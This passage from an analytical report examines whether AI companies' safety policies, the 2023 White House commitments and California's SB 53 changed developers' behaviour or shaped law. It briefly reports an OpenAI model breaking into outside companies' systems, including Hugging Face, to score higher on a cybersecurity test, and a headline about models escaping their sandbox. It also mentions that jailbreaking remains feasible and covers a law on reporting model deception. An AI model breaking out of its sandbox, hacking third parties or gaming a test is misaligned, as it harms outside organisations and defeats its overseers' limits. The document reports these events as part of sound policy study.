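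It is also unclear how much harm the policy prevented. Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on these few subjects was worth the effort. A critic who replied to his post estimated that people could still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. The critic acknowledged spending only about five hours on the question. But Anthropic's later discovery of an eleven-month gap in one of its filters is another reason to doubt that the protection was as strong as intended. The evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's priorities is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced harm.

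### Did other developers follow?

Other developers published similar policies within months, but governments were pressing them to do so at the same time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make safety commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy, and METR publishes its general proposal |
| Autumn 2023 | The British government asks leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November summit at Bletchley Park |
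| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies at a summit in Seoul agree to publish such policies |

Four more companies later made the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

There are at least three explanations for the spread. Developers may have imitated Anthropic, they may all have responded to the same political pressure, or they may have given a new name to things they already did. METR's comparison of the twelve policies helps to distinguish between these explanations:

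| Element | Number of policies with it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company follows the policy | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

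The elements that all twelve policies share are weak evidence of imitation, since almost any large software company could have said in 2022 that it had safeguards and some form of oversight. Weight security isn't good evidence of Anthropic's influence either, because the seven companies had promised it to the White House two months before Anthropic's policy came out. Cohere seems the most likely to have relabelled existing practices. Its policy deals with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs and has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting anything.

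The eight policies with conditions for halting development probably did more than relabel existing practices, since a company that was only describing what it already did would have had little reason to say when it would stop building a model. But the Seoul commitments also included setting thresholds and not developing or deploying a model if its risks couldn't be kept below them. A developer that wrote its policy after May 2024 could have taken both ideas from the Seoul text without consulting Anthropic's policy.

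Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that could help people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's covers models that could help anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The similar wording suggests that the companies shared more than a worry about biological weapons. However, METR compared later versions of both policies, which don't show where the wording began. OpenAI may have borrowed from Anthropic, Anthropic from OpenAI, or both from the same experts. An evaluator would need the first versions and, ideally, the drafts to tell which.

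There is good evidence that these policies had a common cause. Karnofsky recalls that they appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak, a few months after Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists had warned publicly of catastrophe. Every leading developer was under the same pressure, and the British government asked them directly for their policies. OpenAI would therefore probably have published some sort of safety policy even if Anthropic hadn't.

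Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described one way imitation might work. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get the job. Amodei doesn't name a particular practice in the passage, so it doesn't show that the RSP spread this way.

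Political pressure explains why so many companies published some kind of policy, while the work of METR and Karnofsky probably explains why so many of the policies link thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic deserves credit for trying the idea first, but how much depends on how soon another developer would have adopted METR's proposal. Karnofsky also thinks the policies influenced legislation, a claim the next section examines for California.

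### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

The White House commitments of 2023 offer a broader test of whether companies keep their public promises. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately made all 480 judgements and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

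| Company or group | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The results varied just as much between commitments. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they don't make models that produce these. The other half averaged 84%. No company got the point for supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI, although all sixteen had promised to.

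These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security might keep the details secret, so a zero doesn't prove that it broke its promise. Wang and colleagues also gave points for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

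Even a perfect measure of compliance wouldn't show what the commitments caused. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average, and the September group scored 45%. The July group had slightly longer to publish documents, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those practices explain both why the July group signed early and why it scored higher.

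A difference-in-differences estimate of the commitments' effect would need scores from before the companies signed and scores for similar companies that never did. Suppose a signatory met 16 indicators before signing and 20 afterwards, while a similar company that didn't sign went from 14 to 17. The estimated effect is

(20 − 16) − (17 − 14) = 1 indicator

The signatory would score 67%, although the commitments added only about 3 percentage points. A low score can hide a larger effect, because a company that met 30% of the indicators might have met only 10% without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitments changed anything.

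The low scores suggest that a public promise is not enough by itself. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic made weight security a priority across the company. Eleven of the companies that had promised weight security, by contrast, published no evidence of it. The companies' different businesses may explain part of the gap, since some build few models of their own. But Anthropic also had a senior official who was responsible for the policy and met regularly with the teams involved, while the White House commitments included no way to check whether anyone carried them out.

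### Dropping the implied pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its responsible scaling policy with version 3. The old policy seemed to commit the company to pausing development or deployment, alone if necessary, whenever its safeguards weren't good enough for a model's capabilities. The new one presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals meant to be ambitious but achievable.

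Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. In its 2023 proposal, METR had suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, had tried everything else to prevent the danger, and openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy had also always allowed revisions. The critic who replied to his post called the change a meaningful breach of a promise. The critic wrote that Anthropic's employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often in answer to complaints that Anthropic was advancing AI capabilities. These accounts are compatible, because the text could allow a way out that many employees didn't expect the company to take.

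Many people had therefore given Anthropic credit in advance for a pause that might never happen. A promise of this kind can be valued as

value of the promise = chance that the situation arises × increase in the chance of pausing because of the promise × benefit of pausing

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready, and that a pause would then be worth 100 units. The promise to pause is worth 20 units if it makes a pause 50 percentage points more likely, but only 2 if it makes one 5 points more likely. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, which implies a value near the lower figure.

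The threat of a pause might also have helped by making people work harder on safeguards. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came instead from everyone at Anthropic knowing that the leaders supported the public goals, and that missing them would embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews. If he is right, the roadmap should work about as well as the old policy did. He calls this an open question, and it will be hard to answer by counting the goals Anthropic meets, because the company chose the new ones to be achievable.

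### A delay without a commitment

Nine months later, in November 2026, Anthropic slowed down anyway, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

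Anthropic evidently didn't need the old wording in order to slow down, though more than two years under it may have accustomed the staff to the idea that safeguards should come before training. The delay doesn't contradict Karnofsky, who accepted that a unilateral pause could sometimes be right and objected to promising one in advance. It fits less easily with Anthropic's argument in June that any pause would need the other leading developers to take part, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Still, a six-week delay to one stage of work is much less than the pause Anthropic was discussing.

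People disagree about how large the delay was. Amodei called it "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

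Amodei also announced, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on capabilities. The same group's model gives this a larger effect, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
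| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

The last figure comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which ran the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't independent support for the others. None of these figures measures the purpose Amodei gave for the postponement. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be very valuable even though dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. If the security work would have been finished by January anyway, those three days may be most of the benefit.

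One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had delayed anything, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A training schedule from before the decision would show whether there was a delay.

OpenAI also slowed down in 2026, and there is a better case for giving its own policy some of the credit. In July, one of its models broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after that report, OpenAI paused some work on its next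 model, Astra, and slowed the model down because the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026).

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even while it is still in development. That rule would lead one to expect the August slowdown, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the rule and the break-in. But OpenAI had already paused training once because of the break-in, so it might have slowed Astra without the framework. The best evidence would be a plan for Astra written before July. If that plan already included a slowdown at the Critical level, the framework was probably enough by itself to cause the slowdown.

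A written rule can also be useful to people outside the company. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards. He welcomed the temporary slowdowns that companies had announced by September but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Rivals and governments can't plan around a delay they learn about only after the company has decided on it. The old RSP seemed to offer that predictability, but its escape clause and Anthropic's freedom to revise it meant nobody could rely on it.

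## Who gets credit for California's frontier AI law?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) made frontier safety policies, previously voluntary, a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise the risks of each new model they release, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, and it sets up planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

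The law makes a good test of what an advocacy group contributed, because the bill went through several dated versions and legislative staff explained many of the changes. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, and an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) supply most of the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, a stricter bill |
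| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes an expert working group |
| Early 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53, which mainly covers whistleblowers and CalCompute |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes its final report |
| 9 July 2025 | Wiener announces that SB 53 will also require published safety plans |
| 5 September 2025 | Amendments narrow the bill |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs it |

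Tran (2025) writes in *Governing Frontier AI* that Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill openly, while OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased.

### What each contributor claims

In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener described the law as a joint product: "We worked very hard with the governor to produce a bill" that Newsom would sign.

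In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that back it and often help draft it. SB 53 had three: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. On the day Newsom signed the bill, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) announced the end of "a multi-year campaign of advocacy" led by Wiener and the three sponsors. Before the signing, the sponsors had been more modest. A statement published by Encode said the bill built on the working group's insights and turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. Both accounts can be true, but the sponsors had an obvious reason to credit the governor's own experts while they still needed his signature.

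The working group didn't endorse any bill, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the law's approach to the group's report. Scott Singer, who led *Trust but Verify*, had earlier been a lead writer of that report. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed. The trade groups that opposed the bill wrote that recent amendments had improved it. Newsom claimed that California had struck a balance between protecting communities and helping the industry grow, though ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

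Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, a supporter with less at stake, divides the credit differently. In Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, he gives "great credit" to Wiener and the working group and doesn't mention the sponsors. The omission is weak evidence that the sponsors deserve less credit, because Wiener's office chose the quotation and published it while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill.

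### Comparing the texts

Earlier versions of a provision can show which contributors came too late to have caused it. This table draws on the Assembly committee's analysis and on Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*:

| Provision | SB 1047 | Working group's report | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Written before training, with redacted copies for the public | Companies should disclose risks and how they reduce them | Published "safety and security protocols" | Published "frontier AI frameworks" |
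| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk; the public can also report |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protection could extend beyond reports of lawbreaking | Employees and contractors protected | Only employees who deal with the risk of critical incidents protected |
| Independent audits | Required | Independent evaluation emphasised | Required from 2030 | Not required |

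The Assembly committee matches the safety framework requirement to a passage in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the working group's report. But SB 1047 would already have required developers to write safety plans and publish redacted copies. New York's RAISE Act, which SB 1047 also inspired, requires a safety plan too, and the state legislature passed it on 12 June 2025, five days before the working group published its final report. Any successor to SB 1047 would therefore probably have included such plans, though the working group may still have made it easier for Newsom to accept them.

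Company policies are a more likely source for the details. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, internal oversight and updates. Most of these also appear in METR's list of common elements of developers' policies. Copying could explain the overlap, but researchers who advised the companies may also have advised Wiener's office. As with the Ghanaian health campaign, an odd feature would be stronger evidence than broad agreement, so an evaluator could look for a peculiar definition from one company's policy that reappears in the bill. Drafts with comments from Wiener's staff would be even stronger evidence.

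*Incident reports.* The evidence for the working group's influence is better here. Its report recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and lets members of the public do so. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this is one of the differences between SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Suppose an evaluator starts with 0.50 confidence that the report shaped this provision, and thinks the chance of such a match was 0.60 if it did and 0.15 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the evaluator's confidence to 0.80.

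The governor's office may also have influenced the same provision. In an earlier version, as Encode described it, developers would report incidents to the Attorney General, whom Californians elect separately. Under the final law, they report to the Office of Emergency Services, part of the governor's administration. Encode also told a reporter that Newsom's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The change fits that account, but an emergency office is also a natural place to send incident reports. An email from Newsom's staff asking for the change would confirm the office's role.

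The working group can't have been the original source of the whistleblower protections. SB 1047 had a version of them, and a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis shows that SB 53 protected whistleblowers before Wiener added the other requirements. Tran offers another possible cause, the outcry in May 2024 over agreements that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. The outcry may have won votes for the protections, but it wasn't their original source if the February 2024 text of SB 1047 already included them.

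The September amendments removed contractors, who include many outside testers, from the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes narrowed who qualified. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the signed law still lists contractors as protected, so it is worth checking the law's text.

### Who narrowed the bill?

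The Assembly committee attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns". The cuts include dropping the audits, lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. This is strong evidence that opponents as a group contributed to the final text. Dropping the audits also counts against the claim that SB 53 simply carried out the working group's report, which emphasised independent evaluation.

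Crediting a particular opponent with a particular cut is harder. The committee lists the increase in the revenue threshold, from $100 million to $500 million, among the concessions. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill shouldn't depend on a developer's size at all, and quoted the working group in support, so somebody else probably asked for that change. Each opponent's dated list of requested amendments would help show who got what they wanted.

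### Did the failed bill help?

Tran argues that SB 1047's failure shaped SB 53's success. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to the working group. Some of that bill's opponents, including the investor Martin Casado and the policy adviser Dean Ball, praised SB 53 as more balanced. Anthropic also said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 before supporting SB 53.

The failed bill may also have done harm by delaying a law by a year and giving opponents time to organise. If Wiener had instead introduced a lighter bill like SB 53 in 2024, and Newsom had signed it to take effect in January 2025, California would have had such a law for 36 months by the end of 2027, compared with 24 months under SB 53. If the lighter bill had a 50% chance of becoming law, and its failure would have meant no law before 2028, the expected time with a law is 18 months, so SB 1047 helped. If the chance was 80%, the expected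 time is about 29 months, so SB 1047 caused a delay. The two strategies break even if the chance was two thirds.

Newsom's veto message doesn't reveal what that chance was. He objected that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models, but a year later he signed a bill with the same computing threshold and an additional revenue threshold. His stated objection therefore can't be the whole explanation. The lighter duties, the working group's support and growing evidence of danger from AI could all have changed his mind. His staff's private advice on the two bills would show which mattered to his office.

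### Could the law have passed without these sponsors?

The case that the sponsors helped as a group is fairly strong. They backed SB 53 from its early version, and an official analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists them as the bill's "source". But Wiener had already written SB 1047 and would probably have tried again without them. The Assembly committee also lists more than fifty supporters (counting Encode three times, under slightly different names), including unions, children's advocates and AI safety organisations. Some of these might have done the sponsors' work if the sponsors had not.

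Any one sponsor may have been replaceable even if all three together were not. Suppose that together they raised the chance of a law in 2025 from 40% to 70%, and that any two of them would have raised it to 65%. Each sponsor's counterfactual contribution is then 5 percentage points, although the three together contributed 30. A funder deciding whether to keep supporting Encode would need the smaller figure, unless the other two sponsors were likely to close as well.

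Encode's account of its other work shows how advocacy groups tend to describe their role. Its website lists "Passed first U.S. law on AI in nuclear weapons launch" among its achievements and refers to "our provision". Only Congress can pass a federal law, but an evaluator could check whether the provision was Encode's by comparing the group's proposed wording with the final text.

The same check would work for SB 53. The most useful documents would be the sponsors' first drafts, the emails in which Wiener's staff accepted or rejected them, and notes from meetings with the governor's office. OpenAI has already tried to get some of this material. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin says the company demanded his communications with California lawmakers about the bill, which he calls intimidation. An evaluator would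 need the sponsors to share such records willingly, and would also have to ask Wiener's office for its copies in case the sponsors left out suggestions that were rejected.

Without those records, it is credible that the three sponsors helped get the law passed, but not that each of them was necessary for California to have such a law.

### Does regulation follow what companies already do?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that, in the present political climate, governments find it much easier to require what AI developers already do than what none of them does. He thinks policies like Anthropic's supplied much of the content of recent AI laws. The history of SB 53 mostly fits:

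| Possible requirement | Existing practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Common among leading developers | Required |
| Report on each new model | Common, though the detail varied | Required |
| Stopping development if safeguards are inadequate | Promised in some policies | Not required |
| Outside review | Still experimental at Anthropic in 2026, according to Karnofsky | Audits cut |
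| Ability to shut a model down completely | Critics of SB 1047 called it technically infeasible | Left out of SB 53 |
| Reporting dangerous deception by a model | Wiener's office called the duty a world first | Required, in limited circumstances |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* supports the same view, noting that much of the law requires practices that major companies already claim to follow.

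Cost could explain this pattern just as well. Publishing a policy is fairly cheap, so companies are likely both to do it voluntarily and to tolerate a law requiring it. Audits and pauses are expensive, so companies avoid them and lobby against requiring them. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs a cheap requirement that no company had adopted, or an expensive one that most had. The duty to report deception is closest to the first kind. It stayed in the law, which suggests that a new requirement can pass if it costs little. But lawmakers limited it to deception that materially increases the risk of catastrophe and excluded deception in tests designed to provoke it, so it is only a mild counterexample.

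Audits may provide a better test of Karnofsky's rule. In 2026 California adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The rule will look stronger if the state waits to require audits of frontier developers until most of them commission audits themselves, and weaker if it requires them sooner.

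### Has the law changed deployment?

The twelve developers in METR's comparison had all published safety policies before the law took effect. Some may have been preparing for the law, but many of the policies were much older. For those companies, the main change in January 2026 was that they could now be fined for breaking their own policies.

The first public dispute over this came within weeks. OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards its framework required. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.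 The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The law gave the watchdog a legal argument, but OpenAI still released the model, so the episode doesn't show that the law made deployment safer.

KQED found that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report its July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the reporting duty mainly covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, so the disclosure can't be credited to SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) had warned in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the final bill set a much higher threshold for reporting than earlier drafts. If the July 2025 text would have covered the break-in, whoever secured the September amendment bears some responsibility for the law not covering it.

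The following month OpenAI asked California to extend the law it had lobbied against. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted stronger security and compulsory monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing. The existing law gave OpenAI something to extend, but the break-in better explains the timing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggested another motive, that costly rules would hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors.

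Anthropic told lawmakers that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law hasn't prevented all such cuts. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, and KQED cites a Future of Life Institute report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned similar promises. Some of these changes may have come before SB 53 took effect, but the law still lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI adds that the law sets no minimum standard and provides no systematic way to check compliance.

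SB 53 may have had more influence on other states. New York and Illinois also had frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California inspired them. This can be only partly true of New York, because the RAISE Act passed the legislature more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. California could still have influenced the governor's decision to sign or the final wording. An evaluator could compare the RAISE Act's June 2025 text with the law as enacted. Any passages that were added later and match SB 53 would be strong evidence of copying. Illinois acted after California, so its lawmakers could have imitated SB 53, but they could also have drawn on SB 1047, New York's bill or the companies' own policies.

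Better evidence on compliance should begin to arrive in 2027. From 1 January, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblower disclosures. Both reports will be anonymized and will combine information from all developers, so they can't show whether any one company changed a release because of the law. To establish that, an evaluator would need the company's internal release decisions from before and after January 2026, and some sign that staff delayed a model or added a safeguard because the framework had become legally binding. The most useful companies to study would be those with the weakest earlier disclosures. Tran gives the example of Grok's developer, xAI, which had been criticized for opaque safety testing.
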